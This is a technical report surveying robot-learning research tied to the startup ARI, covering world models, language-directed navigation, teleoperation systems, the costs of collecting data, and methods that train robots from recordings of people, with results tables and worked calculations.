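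Combining demonstrations with practice helps because a robot that acts at random may never lift a cup, and so never receive the reward for lifting it. Demonstrations show the robot what success looks like, and it can then improve on them through practice. But at the start of practice, Newt's value estimates were too inaccurate for good planning. The researchers therefore kept its plans close to the demonstrated behaviour and gradually removed this restriction over the first 12% of training.

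Newt scored higher overall than two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and FastTD3, after 100 million steps of practice. But that figure excludes the practice behind the demonstrations it learned from, which came from 200 single-task TD-MPC2 agents trained for 5 million steps each, or a billion in total. In three of the ten groups of tasks, including Atari games, Newt often did about as well as plain behaviour cloning.

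Newt's ability to learn new tasks was more impressive. On 20 unfamiliar tasks, a pretrained Newt began with an average score of 0.192 out of 1, compared with 0.013 for an untrained model. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, the pretrained model averaged 0.868 and the one trained from scratch averaged 0.480. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) still warn users of the released models not to expect reliable performance on new tasks without further training.

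Language was one reason, because each task had only one fixed instruction and Newt had little chance to learn what individual words meant. When Newt had to push an unfamiliar object, it succeeded 0.3% of the time if the instruction named the object correctly, and 21% of the time if the instruction called it a cube, a word Newt had seen in training. When it had to pick up an object, it did better with the correct name, succeeding 10.5% of the time, and never succeeded with "cube".

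Hansen and colleagues also had Newt plan up to 48 steps and carry them out without new observations, although it had trained on sequences of only three steps. In most of the eight tasks tested, it did nearly as well as when it replanned constantly. In one failure, a simulated lander didn't slow down after reaching its target. Adding camera images barely changed the overall score, but raised the score for one group of tasks, which involved handling objects on a desk, by 0.125.

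### When the predictions are wrong

A planner trusts its model, so a wrong prediction can become a wrong movement. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied such errors in a different kind of world model, one that predicts video frames. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 427 hours of video from simulated tasks and found three kinds of failure:

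- It may misperceive the scene before predicting anything, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze's walls with those of a maze from training.
- It may ignore the action and predict the same future whichever way the robot moves.
- It may predict something impossible, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in the game Pong.

They argue that all three come mainly from situations with too little training data. One of their warning signals turns a predicted list of numbers $\hat{z}$ into an image and back again:

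$$u = \lVert \hat{z} - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat{z})) \rVert$$

A prediction that resembles the training data should come through the round trip almost unchanged, so a large $u$ suggests a mistake. After correction for the amount of motion in the scene, this signal and two others had a correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with the real errors.

Hansen and Wang then used the signal to decide what data to collect. The system simulated several possible sequences of actions, carried out the one with the highest estimated prediction error, and trained on the result. They compared this curiosity-driven method with other ways of collecting 50 attempts at each of ten unfamiliar tasks.

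| Source of the new data | Average score (out of 1) |
|---|---|
| No new data | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policies | 0.362 |
| People playing | 0.362 |

Data collected through curiosity worked almost as well as data from experts, and collecting it required neither a person nor an already trained policy. Data from random actions made the model perform worse than adding no new data, which suggests that collecting hours of experience without regard to what they contain can do harm. However, each score comes from only three runs per task, so small differences could be due to chance.

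The study used one model size and no physical robots, so it can't show how much a larger model would help or whether the method works in a kitchen. Curiosity could also be dangerous there, because a robot that seeks out the actions it understands least may drop a glass to learn the result. It would need separate limits on what it could try.

### Giving directions in words

Wang's research with Nvidia started from models that had already learned a lot about images and language but performed poorly at spatial reasoning. *SpatialRGPT*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, lets a user mark regions of a picture and ask about the distance or direction between them. It adds depth information to a vision-language model and trains it on questions generated from three-dimensional reconstructions of scenes. A robot could use the answers to determine whether a cup is in front of or behind a bottle.

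The 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues extended this to several views of the same scene. Its model, SR-3D, puts ordinary images and three-dimensional data into a common format. A user can mark an object in a single frame, or in 3D, without marking it again in every view. Like the earlier model, SR-3D answers questions about space but does not move a robot. ML Anthology's *Wang, Xiaolong* lists the paper at ICLR 2026, the same conference as Newt.

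NaVILA uses a vision-language-action model to follow a person's directions, such as "Go to the chair and stop". The model processes the current camera image and a sample of earlier ones, then produces a short command in ordinary words, such as "turn right 30 degrees". A simple program extracts the movement and the number and converts them into a speed and a duration. Forward speed is fixed at half a metre per second, so "move forward 75 cm" takes 1.5 seconds. Turning 30 degrees takes one second.

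A separate policy moves the legs. On the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, it controls 12 joints and uses a laser scanner to map the height of the ground and nearby obstacles. Cheng and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, using an asymmetric critic like Pinto's. It collided with obstacles about a quarter as often as a policy trained with an extra imitation stage, similar to the teacher-student training in ExBody2.

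Separating the language model from the leg controller lets the same model direct a different robot if engineers replace the controller. It also lets the model learn from video of people, because a command like "turn left" means the same thing for any body. The researchers took 2,000 first-person walking tours from YouTube, estimated how the camera had moved, and turned the results into 20,000 routes with written directions. They also trained the model on simulated routes and general questions about images.

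They then tested NaVILA on physical robots with 25 instructions, repeated three times each. Simple instructions contained one or two commands, while complex ones contained at least three and could lead through several rooms. (An-Chieh Cheng, the joint first author, is not Xuxin Cheng, whom Cheng and colleagues thank for helping to set up another robot.)

| Place and type of instruction | Go2, full NaVILA | Go2, no YouTube videos | Go2, GPT-4o | Booster T1 humanoid, full NaVILA |
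|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace, simple | 100% | 60% | 67% | 93% |
| Workspace, complex | 80% | 73% | 33% | 67% |
| Home, simple | 100% | 47% | 53% | not tested |
| Home, complex | 67% | 40% | 0% | not tested |
| Outdoors, simple | 100% | 0% | 67% | 89% |
| Outdoors, complex | 83% | 0% | 50% | not tested |

The Go2 succeeded in 88% of its runs. The published rates imply that it completed all 39 runs with simple instructions and 27 of 36 with complex ones. Without the YouTube videos, its success rate would drop to about 44% overall and to zero outdoors, which is strong evidence that video of people can help a robot with a very different body. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative, since nobody had trained that model to give a robot directions and much stronger general models are now available.

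The humanoid results matter more for ARI. The T1 used the same language model without retraining, even though its camera was at a different height and angle. It did slightly worse than the Go2 and was not tested on navigating a home. In simulation, the larger Unitree H1 also did worse than the Go2, reaching its goal 45% of the time versus 50%.

In a further simulated test, NaVILA was given imaginary legs that carried out every command perfectly, but it still succeeded only 51% of the time, barely more than with the Go2's legs. Better walking would therefore have helped the Go2 very little, which suggests that most failures came from poor decisions about where to go.

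NaVILA also needed help with those decisions from a person who knew the way. A typical complex instruction was to walk out of the room, turn right, enter the next room and stop at the table, but someone who asks a household robot to put a cup in the kitchen doesn't usually describe the route. Unlike OK-Robot, NaVILA didn't need a scan of the building, but it couldn't pick up the cup when it arrived.

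### Which of these methods is "self-learning"?

SiliconANGLE assumed that the "self-learning" Meta wanted from ARI's team means learning by trial and error. If so, the term fits TD-MPC2 and Newt best, but it also fits NaVILA's leg controller and most of the group's work on walking and robot hands, so it gives little indication of which research Meta had in mind.

Meta may instead have meant learning without human labels, as in Wang's video tracking or the grasping robots that Pinto built with Gupta. It could also have meant a robot that chooses what to practice, as in the curiosity experiments, though Hansen and Wang published those a month after the sale. Or it could have meant a model that keeps learning while in use. Wang has co-authored several papers on that idea since 2020, including the 2021 paper with Pinto on adapting a policy without a reward.

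No public source shows whether ARI used any of these methods. Newt's mixture of demonstrations and practice would suit a company that was collecting recordings of people, but ARI could not have copied it directly, because Newt's demonstrations included the exact action and a reward for every step. A headset recording of someone washing a cup contains no robot commands or rewards. Hansen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that success labels, human preferences or similarity to a picture of the goal could replace missing rewards, but they called doing so at large scale an open problem.

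## How do people steer robots remotely to produce training data?

Teleoperation data includes the robot commands that recordings of people lack. Wang's and Pinto's groups had both built teleoperation systems before the two men founded ARI.

### From the operator's hands to the robot's

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Open-TeleVision*, describe a system in which the operator wears an Apple Vision Pro headset and sees through the robot's cameras. It repeats this cycle 60 times a second:

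1. The headset measures the positions and angles of the operator's head, wrists and fingers and sends them to a server.
2. The server retargets the finger positions to the robot's hands.
3. It works out where the robot's wrists should be and solves for arm joint angles that would put them there.
4. It sends all the target angles to the motors, including those in the neck.
5. The robot sends back video from two cameras set side by side, one for each of the operator's eyes.

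During a demonstration, the system saves images and joint angles. The operator finishes with a fixed gesture, which stays in the recording so that the policy learns when to stop.

The finger calculation is close to the one in DexMV, which matched vectors on the human and robot hands. This one uses seven vectors. Five run from the wrist to the fingertips, and two run from the thumb to the index and middle fingers. The software multiplies all seven by 1.1 because the robot's hand is larger. When the operator pinches, the thumb-to-finger vector shrinks to zero, and 1.1 times zero is still zero, so the software directs the robot's fingers to close completely too.

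To move the robot's arms, the software copies the positions of the operator's wrists relative to the head. If the operator's hand is 40 centimetres in front of the head and 20 below it, the robot's hand goes to the same place relative to its own head. The software calculates the joint angles that put the hand there, which is called inverse kinematics. A hand's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, but each arm has seven joints, so many combinations of angles put the hand in the same position and orientation. The software chooses among them to avoid poses, such as a fully stretched arm, from which the hand cannot move easily in every direction.

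The robot's neck follows the operator's head, so the demonstrations also record where to look. On the Unitree H1, the policy learned to output 28 numbers: 14 for the arms, 12 for the hands and 2 for the neck. A camera that turns can use a narrower view. Cheng and colleagues calculated that a fixed wide-angle camera would give the policy almost three times as much image data to process and cut its speed from 83 to 42 updates a second. They did not test whether the fixed camera would also make the policy fail more often.

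### What the robots learned from it

The researchers used two humanoids, the H1 with five-fingered hands and the Fourier GR-1 with simple grippers. The robots' legs stayed still, though Mobile-TeleVision and AMO later added leg movement. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task and ran each policy five times, with several objects per run in every task except folding. They also trained versions that received only the left camera's image.

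| Task and robot | Demonstrations | Success with both cameras | Success with one camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort cans by colour, H1 | 10 (16 minutes in total) | Pick up 92%, place 88% | Pick up 46%, place 52% |
| Sort cans by colour, GR-1 | 10 (10 minutes) | Pick up 87%, place 60% | Pick up 73%, place 63% |
| Insert cans into slots, H1 | 20 (28 minutes) | Pick up 90%, insert 87% | Pick up 47%, insert 63% |
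| Fold a towel twice, H1 | 20 (15 minutes) | All steps 100% | Moving the towel 60%, other steps 100% |
| Take out a tube and pass it between hands, H1 | 20 (31 minutes) | All steps 100% | Take out 70%, pass 95%, place 100% |

These are good results for half an hour of data or less. But each run had ten cans, and with success rates of 92% and 88% for the two steps on each can, the H1 would sort all ten without help only about 12% of the time if the steps were independent. The cans also started within a small area. In a separate test on a grid 12 centimetres wide, the H1 picked up every can in the parts that the demonstrations had covered well, but sometimes failed near the edges.

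The second camera helped most with grasping, which depends on judging distance. The policy's vision network also mattered. Even with both cameras, replacing it with an older one reduced the success rate for picking up the can in the insertion task from 90% to 53%.

The GR-1's poor score for placing had another cause. Its gripper covered most of the can, and the policy's memory effectively spanned only about a second, so it no longer held the can's colour when the robot had to choose a box. When the researchers added coloured labels that stayed visible, the placement success rate rose from 60% to 100%.

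Stereo vision also helped the operators. Four graduate students practised for about five minutes and then did all four tasks with the H1. With stereo video they never failed, and they finished 27% to 32% faster on average than with one camera. With one camera, their success rate was 50% on the tube task and 71% on can insertion. The sample was small, but all four did worse at both tasks without stereo. *CaFe-TeleVision* (2025), which presents a later system, also rates live stereo video as more faithful than a 3D reconstruction of the scene.

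One author, in Boston, steered the H1 in San Diego, about 3,000 miles away. The operator could not feel what the robot touched, which Cheng and colleagues considered a limitation, especially when the robot's hands blocked the view.

### Cameras, headsets and vibrating fingertips

Wang's group had started with cheaper equipment. *AnyTeleop* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a joint project with Nvidia, tracked the operator's bare hand with an ordinary or depth camera. The system worked with many combinations of robot arm and hand, physical and simulated. On ten tasks with a physical arm, a trained operator succeeded 86% of the time, compared with the 70% that another group had reported for its own system on the same model of robot. AnyTeleop lost track of hands that moved too fast and misjudged fingers hidden behind the rest of the hand.

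*OPEN TEACH* (Iyer, Peng and colleagues, 2024), by Pinto's group and a researcher at Meta, uses a consumer headset, the Meta Quest 3. The operator sees the real robot through the headset, alongside windows showing close-ups from the robot's cameras. This gives natural depth vision, but the operator has to be in the same room as the robot. The researchers used the system for 38 tasks. Policies trained on the data succeeded 86% of the time on ten of them, but six of those ten were simulated. On the four physical tasks, the rate was 78%, and those policies were trained on three to six demonstrations and then trained further by reinforcement learning.

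Ding, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Bunny-VisionPro*, worked on two-handed tasks and safety. Their software chooses the arm's joint angles by minimising three costs together:

$$L_{\text{arm}} = L_{\text{reach}} + L_{\text{awkward}} + L_{\text{collision}}$$

One penalty grows as the robot's hand gets further from its target, another applies near awkward arm poses, and a third grows as parts of the robot get close to each other. To calculate distances quickly, the software treats each part of the arm as a row of spheres. Using all three penalties takes about 16 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 for the first alone, but the software can still run 60 times a second.

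They also built a device that lets the operator feel contact. Pressure sensors in the robot's fingertips control small vibration motors on the operator's fingers. Five beginners tried two tasks with and without vibration, and the vibration maintained or improved their success rate in nine of the ten comparisons. But the operators could barely feel light touches, and the researchers had recorded their training data before they built the device.

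| System | Tracking equipment | Control rate | What the operator sees and feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyTeleop | One or more cameras, plus a computer with a graphics card | Hand tracking 25 times a second, arm commands 120 | The robot itself, or a simulated scene in a web browser |
| Open Teach | Quest 3, about $500 | Up to 90, but 5 on the Stretch | The real robot through the headset, plus camera windows |
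| Open-TeleVision | Vision Pro, $3,499 at its 2024 launch | 60 | Live stereo video from the robot's head |
| Bunny-VisionPro | Vision Pro, plus vibration motors at $1.20 each | Just over 60 | Video in the headset and vibration at the fingertips |

A better steering system lets an operator record more data in the same time. Ding and colleagues compared their system, Bunny-VisionPro, with a version of AnyTeleop that used the same headset and robot. The operator needed 301 attempts and 3.8 hours to record 240 successful demonstrations of six tasks with Bunny-VisionPro, compared with 375 attempts and 7.7 hours with AnyTeleop. Policies trained on the Bunny-VisionPro data also performed better, succeeding 78% of the time on three of the tasks, compared with 56% for policies trained on the AnyTeleop data.

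SiliconANGLE suggested that Meta wanted ARI's teleoperation technology for its smart glasses. This is conjecture, since Meta explained the purchase in terms of controlling humanoids. Open-TeleVision also needs hand tracking and a separate picture for each eye, so glasses lacking either could not run it as designed.

### Steering the whole body

A humanoid's operator also has to control its legs. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on a Unitree G1. The first, which AMO also uses, controls the arms and legs separately. The operator's head and hands guide the upper body, and simple commands set the walking speed and height. In the second, the operator supplies the positions of the head and both hands plus a walking command, and a learned model determines how the legs move. In the third, a headset, two hand controllers and two leg trackers capture the operator's whole body, and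 software maps the movement onto all the robot's joints.

For each method, the researchers recorded 40 demonstrations of every task it could perform and trained a vision-language-action model on them. Each score is the average progress through a task over five attempts.

| Control method | Move a can to a mouse pad | Move a cup to a lower shelf | Open a bin with a foot and throw in a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
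| Separate arms and legs | 67% | 93% | Not possible |
| Head and hands | 40% | Not possible | Not possible |
| Every joint | 87% | 80% | 85% |

Only the third method could do all three tasks. The robot also walked more smoothly with it, taking 12 steps in the can task instead of 42 with separate control. Separate control scored higher on the cup task, but with five attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The main argument for tracking every joint is therefore that it lets people demonstrate more tasks, since a policy cannot learn to press a pedal if the demonstrator could not move the robot's foot.

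The third method gave operators limited control of the hands. They could only open and close two grippers with triggers, while Open-TeleVision's operators could move individual fingers but not the legs. Combining whole-body and finger control is difficult. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* that when separate programs control the body and the hands, small errors in the wrists and fingers add up, so two hands that should meet may miss each other. A learned correction to both sets of commands reduced these errors by 39% to 56%.

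Delay also makes remote control difficult, and some of it is deliberate. A controller balances the robot better if it receives a little of the coming movement in advance, but this means the robot has to lag behind the operator. Without this lag, Hu and colleagues' robot stamped and stuttered as it walked. With a lag of 0.6 seconds, the operator struggled, and a policy trained on the resulting data made only 13% progress on the can task. The team settled on 0.2 seconds, which led to 67% progress in the same test.

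In *GAE*, Yuefan Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained a controller to predict the operator's upcoming movement, which can offset up to 100 milliseconds of delay. In simulation, predicting 100 milliseconds ahead lowered the controller's success rate on the hardest motions only from 93.9% to 92.1%. The controller also takes human movement directly as input, without a separate retargeting step.

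### What an hour of data costs

One operator with one robot can produce at most one hour of data per hour, and in practice produces much less. In a study by Hu and colleagues, a skilled operator needed about 1.5 hours to collect 40 demonstrations of a medium-difficulty task. Forty demonstrations of other tasks in the same study contained about 21 minutes of recorded movement on average. This suggests that only about 23% of the working time becomes data, though the ratio is rough because the tasks differ. Much of the rest goes to resetting the scene and waiting for an overheated robot to cool.

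If $w$ is the operator's hourly wage, $r$ the hourly cost of the robot and $u$ the fraction of time that becomes data, then

$$\text{cost per recorded hour} = \frac{w + r}{u}$$

An operator might earn $25 an hour, the rate ARI offered people to record their own movements. If the robot and its spare parts cost $60,000 and last three years at 2,000 hours a year, they add $10 an hour. Each recorded hour then costs $(25 + 10)/0.233$, or about $150, before rent, supervision and engineering.

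At that price, ten robots working full time would produce about 4,700 hours of data a year for $700,000, which a funded startup might be able to afford. Matching the half a million hours behind GEN-1 would cost about $75 million and require more than 1,000 robots working for a year. If every working minute produced data, the cost would fall to $17.5 million, so in this example the wasted time matters more than the price of the robot.

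Collecting demonstrations is more affordable for a fixed list of chores. Robot Utility Models used about 1,000 demonstrations for most of its tasks. At Hu and colleagues' pace, that many would take 37.5 hours and cost about $1,300, so 1,000 chores would cost $1.3 million. Moving a humanoid between dozens of homes would add considerably to the cost, and a robot trained this way might still fail at a chore that wasn't on the list. The cost is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a general-purpose agent, which was ARI's goal, than to a robot with a known set of jobs.

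Operators can save time by leaving out the walking. Hu and colleagues recorded four new tasks with the robot standing in place, which cut the time for 40 demonstrations from 21 minutes to 13 and made resets quicker. Adding this data to full demonstrations of eight other tasks raised average progress on the new tasks from 33% to 87%, close to the 94% reached with full demonstrations of all twelve. The robot also learned to pour from a cup, a movement missing from the other eight tasks. But each recording still needed an operator and a working humanoid.

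## Can robots learn directly from recordings of people?

When Wang announced ARI's sale, he said that progress would come from learning directly from human experience and "not teleoperation alone". This means at least that recordings of people can reduce the number of robot demonstrations a task needs, and it could mean that they can replace those demonstrations entirely. Wang's university research supports the first claim. Pinto's research aimed to replace robot demonstrations entirely, which now works for some tasks with two-fingered grippers and is only starting to work for humanoids with many-jointed hands.

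### What a recording leaves out

A recording of someone rinsing a cup contains no robot commands or joint readings, and it doesn't show how hard the person squeezed. Skin and sleeves also appear where the robot's camera will show metal and plastic.

People also move differently from robots. In *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people finished tasks about four times as fast as a teleoperated humanoid, and that they unintentionally shifted their shoulders and waists in ways the robot could not copy.

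Researchers mainly use three remedies, often together:

- A shared action space describes both bodies with the same numbers, such as the positions of the wrists and fingertips. Software then calculates the robot's joint angles, as DexMV did for a simulated hand.
- Keypoints replace the camera image as well. The policy receives only the positions of a few points on the hand and the object, so it never sees whether the hand is human.
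- Pretraining on people comes before training on robot data. The model learns from many hours of human video and then adapts to the robot with a smaller set of demonstrations.

None of these recovers force. Measuring it takes a sensor, such as the glove that Pinto's group used to teach a gripper to hold an egg.

### Turning a hand into a gripper command

Zhi Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HumanEgo*, give a complete method for the conversion. They work at the University of Maryland and have no evident connection to ARI. Their system tracks 21 points on each hand with smart glasses and uses five of them. Suppose the points have these coordinates, in centimetres from the wrist:

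| Point | Position |
|---|---|
| Wrist | (0, 0, 0) |
| Base knuckle of the thumb | (−2, 5, 0) |
| Base knuckle of the index finger | (4, 5, 0) |
| Tip of the thumb | (−1, 11, −2) |
| Tip of the index finger | (3, 11, −2) |

The centre of the gripper goes halfway between the two fingertips, at (1, 11, −2). The gripper's opening $g$ depends on the distance $d$ between the fingertips, scaled by the smallest and largest distances for that person:

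$$g = \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

The fingertips here are 4 centimetres apart. If this person's range is 1 to 9 centimetres, the hand is 37.5% open ($g = 3/8$). The robot receives only "open" or "closed", not this percentage.

The gripper also needs an orientation. Its jaws open along the line from the thumb's base knuckle to the index finger's, which is (6, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0) after scaling to length 1. For the forward direction, the software takes the line from the wrist to the midpoint of the two knuckles, (1, 5, 0), and removes the part along the jaws' opening direction. That leaves (0, 5, 0), which scales to (0, 1, 0). The third axis is at right angles to both.

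Calculating the jaw direction from the fingertips would fail just as the robot had to grip, because the fingertips nearly meet in a pinch and the line between them would have almost no length.

The software converts the result into the robot's own coordinates, then uses inverse kinematics to calculate the arm's joint angles. The other three fingers do not affect the command, so this method suits a gripper but not a five-fingered hand.

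Choosing when the gripper should close can also be difficult. Pinto's Point Policy counted the gripper as closed when the fingertips were less than 7 centimetres apart. By that rule, a person holding an 8-centimetre-wide mug would appear to have an open hand, and a robot copying the recording would drop the mug.

### One policy for people and humanoids

Qiu and colleagues, including Wang and Xuxin Cheng, posted their paper in March 2025, two months before ARI's founding. They treated people as another kind of humanoid and trained one policy on both human and robot demonstrations. Their dataset contains 26,824 human demonstrations, recorded with Apple and Meta headsets, and 1,552 teleoperated robot demonstrations. At 30 frames a second, that is about 28 hours of human movement and 6 hours of robot movement.

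The policy outputs 54 numbers for either a human or robot body: the orientations of the head and both wrists (18), and the positions of the wrists (6) and ten fingertips (30). The researchers slowed the human movements to a quarter of their speed and asked the people recording to sit upright. Varying the images' colours and adding blur during training was enough, so they did not edit out the human hands.

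They tested the policy on a Unitree H1 with five-fingered hands and its legs switched off. The new settings in the table below did not appear in the robot data, though some appeared in the human recordings.

| Task | Familiar settings, robot data only | Familiar settings, with human data | New settings, robot data only | New settings, with human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a cup between hands | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 36 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
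| Grasp from the side | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Grasp from above | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 15 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| Pour a drink | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Total | 42 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 59 of 170 | 101 of 170 |

Human data made little difference where the robot data was already good. In new settings, it raised the success rate from 35% to 59%. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of nearly 100%, but the totals give 71%. The most convincing result was in cup passing on red and green tablecloths, which appeared in neither the robot data nor the human data. Successes rose from 22 to 36 out of 40, so the policy had not simply memorised the places people had recorded.

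The shared description and the slower speed were both necessary. With both, the robot grasped a box in one difficult position 4 times in 10. Without slowing the human movements, it succeeded once. When the policy received the robot's state as joint angles and the person's as hand positions, it never succeeded. The researchers think the policy had learned to tell the two bodies apart and treat them as separate problems.

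The policy still struggled with some objects, such as a low box similar in colour to the table, which it usually found but often failed to grip. In another test, successful grasps fell from 21 to 18 out of 40 when people moved their bodies naturally while recording instead of sitting upright. That difference is small enough to be chance, but body movement is a reasonable concern for a company like ARI, which paid people to cook and clean, chores that require moving around.

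Recording people was much faster than teleoperating a robot. A grasp took 4.1 seconds to record with a headset and 19.7 seconds by teleoperation, including the time to reset the scene. Pouring took 4.9 and 37.3 seconds. At ARI's rate of $25 an hour, plus $10 an hour for a robot, a grasp would cost about 3 cents to record with a headset and 19 cents by teleoperation. Pouring would cost about 3 cents and 36 cents.

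### Pretraining on people

Those recordings showed the same tasks that the robot had to do. Two months after ARI's founding, Wang and researchers at several universities and Nvidia tried more general recordings. In *EgoVLA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), they trained a vision-language-action model on public first-person recordings of people assembling furniture, changing batteries and using tools. They sampled three images a second from roughly 46 hours of these recordings, which gave about 500,000 images, each paired with hand movements.

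The model receives six images covering the past second, a written instruction and the current hand pose. It predicts the next second of movement for both wrists and hands, using 15 numbers to describe the shape of each hand. After pretraining, its predictions of a person's wrist position were off by about 8 centimetres on average. That is accurate enough to show whether someone is reaching into a drawer or out of it, but not accurate enough to pick up a can.

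Yang and colleagues then tested the model on 12 tasks with a simulated H1. Without robot training, it failed every task, including pouring, which people had demonstrated in the videos. So they trained it further on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each task, between one and six hours of robot data in total.

| Training data | Short tasks, familiar background | Short tasks, new background | Long tasks, familiar background | Long tasks, new background |
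|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the robot data, no human video | 65% | 51% | 27% | 11% |
| All the robot data and human video | 78% | 69% | 46% | 29% |
| Half the robot data and human video | 48% | Not reported | 7% | Not reported |

Human video added 13 to 19 percentage points in every column. But for these tasks, the model trained on half the robot data improved more from another 50 robot demonstrations per task than from 46 hours of human video. The new backgrounds changed only the look of the room and table, so the test shows little about new objects or chores.

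Wang's laboratory kept working on the problem while ARI operated. *In-N-On* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combines recordings of everyday activity with recordings of the target tasks, the kinds of data that the two earlier papers used. The paper lists Wang and Cheng under UC San Diego.

### Pinto's attempt to use no robot data

Pinto's group tried to remove robot demonstrations altogether. In *Point Policy* (2025), Haldar and Pinto described a method with three steps:

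1. Two fixed cameras film a person doing the task. Software finds the thumb and index finger in both images and calculates their positions in three dimensions.
2. Someone marks the important points on the object, such as the corners of a towel, in a single image for each task. Vision models then find the same points in every other recording and follow them as they move.
3. A policy learns to predict where the hand's points will go next. On the robot, the same points sit on the gripper, and geometry turns their predicted positions into a movement about six times a second.

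The group trained its policies on 190 human demonstrations of eight tasks, such as closing a drawer, folding a towel and putting bread on a plate, and used no robot data. The robot, a single arm with a gripper, succeeded 88% of the time on average, 75 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The lead was almost as large with unfamiliar objects, and background clutter had little effect.

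Clutter doesn't disrupt the policy because it isn't part of the policy's input. The same design could be dangerous in a kitchen, since the input would also leave out a glass in the robot's way unless someone had marked points on it. The method also needs cameras whose exact position relative to the robot is known, which rules out most existing video of people.

*EgoZero* (Liu, Adeniji and Zhan, with Pinto and others, 2025) recorded people through Aria smart glasses, which Meta makes for research, instead of fixed cameras. With 20 minutes of data for each of seven tasks, and again no robot data, a robot arm with a gripper succeeded 70% of the time. The paper appeared in May 2025, the month Pinto and Wang founded ARI, and is the closest published match to the ambitious version of Wang's claim.

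This research is more directly connected to Meta's glasses than the founders' teleoperation research is, although Meta has not given that connection as a reason for buying ARI. Pinto also worked with Meta researchers on *Dexterity from Smart Lenses* (2025), whose method, AINA, uses everyday recordings of people to control multi-fingered robot hands. Zhi Wang and colleagues group AINA with Point Policy and EgoZero as methods that represent the scene as points and need no robot data.

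*Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) extends Pinto's method from grippers to dexterous hands, an important step for anyone building a humanoid. It notes that the original method and its first extension controlled only grippers. Neither used internet video, so someone still had to record every task.

### An outside test of EgoZero and Point Policy

HumanEgo's developers compared their system with five earlier methods that learn from human video, including EgoZero and Point Policy. Every method received the same 30 minutes of human recordings for each of four tasks. The robot had to put a croissant on a plate, restack three cups, water flowers using two arms, and turn a crank three times. Each method had 40 attempts per task.

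| Method | Training data per task | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEgo | 30 minutes of human video | 92.5% |
| HumanEgo | 15 minutes of human video | 75.0% |
| ACT, a standard imitation method | 30 minutes of teleoperation | 51.2% |
| Best of the five earlier methods | 30 minutes of human video | 45.0% |
| Worst of the five earlier methods | 30 minutes of human video | 1.9% |

EgoZero and Point Policy had the lowest scores of the five, and the lower of the two corresponds to 3 successes in 160 attempts. Most of their failures happened at the grasp, because the gripper arrived slightly to one side of the object and could not recover.

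These scores are far below the 70% and 88% the methods' developers reported. But Zhi Wang and colleagues tested their own versions of the rival methods, giving every human-video method the same tracking software and robot controller. This made the comparison more even, but may have removed parts the originals relied on, such as Point Policy's two fixed cameras. The tasks also differed, and restacking the cups allowed an error of only about a centimetre. The result is good evidence that these methods don't transfer easily to a new setup, but only weak evidence that they fail in general.

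HumanEgo's main change was to describe where the hand is relative to each object, instead of giving every point a position in the room. On the flower-watering task, a policy trained only on ordinary images of people succeeded 7.5% of the time. Removing the person's arm from the images and drawing a gripper in its place raised this to 20%. Even a policy trained on images of the robot itself, with no difference in appearance, reached only 32.5%. Adding the relative positions to the unedited human images raised the rate from 7.5% to 85%. For this task, the lack of precise information about where things were was a much bigger obstacle than the robot's different appearance.

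The method therefore depends on accurate hand tracking. The glasses use two side cameras to estimate depth, and the robot served the croissant 95% of the time with their tracking data. With software that tracks hands from a single ordinary camera, the rate fell to 45%, 32.5% or zero, depending on the program. Its estimates of the hand's distance were off by 5 to 11 centimetres. YouTube videos have the same problem, while a virtual-reality headset with good hand tracking would avoid much of it. ARI's paid recordings could therefore have been more useful per hour than internet video, if they included the tracking data.

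HumanEgo also provides the most direct test of human data against teleoperation. The researchers trained the same policy for the croissant task on 30 minutes of data, varying the share that came from recordings of people. With only teleoperation data, the robot succeeded 65% of the time. The success rate rose to 72.5%, 77.5% and 90% as the human share increased to a quarter, a half and three quarters, and reached 95% with human data alone. The human recordings had smoother movements, less idle time and more varied object positions.

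This contradicts the EgoVLA result, in which robot data was essential. The results probably differ because HumanEgo used a gripper, precise tracking and recordings of the exact task, while EgoVLA had to control two five-fingered hands after training mostly on recordings of other tasks. HumanEgo cannot handle an object that slips or turns in the gripper, and its precision stops improving at about a centimetre, which is too coarse for plugging in a cable.

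### Humanoids in 2026

Several groups have since tested human recordings on whole humanoids. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) used robot data from laboratories and recordings of people in everyday places to teach a robot four tasks that combined walking with handling objects. Adding the human data helped everywhere, but most in places the robot data did not cover. Qiu and colleagues had found the same pattern with a robot that stood still.

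Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HuGE*, measured the effect on one long task. A Unitree G1 had to walk to a table, pick up a bottle of cola, carry it to a bin, crouch and put it inside. Three versions of the policy had 30 attempts each:

- With 110 robot demonstrations, it succeeded 13 times (43%).
- With 400 human demonstrations added, it succeeded 18 times (60%).
- With robot hands drawn over the human ones in those recordings, it succeeded 20 times (67%).

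The gap between 13 and 20 successes could be partly luck, since the 95% ranges for the true success rates overlap (27% to 61% and 49% to 81%). The drawn-on hands added only two successes, which fits HumanEgo's finding that appearance is a minor obstacle. Five of the ten remaining failures happened while picking up the bottle, when the heavy hands made the robot unsteady, a problem that more human video would not fix.

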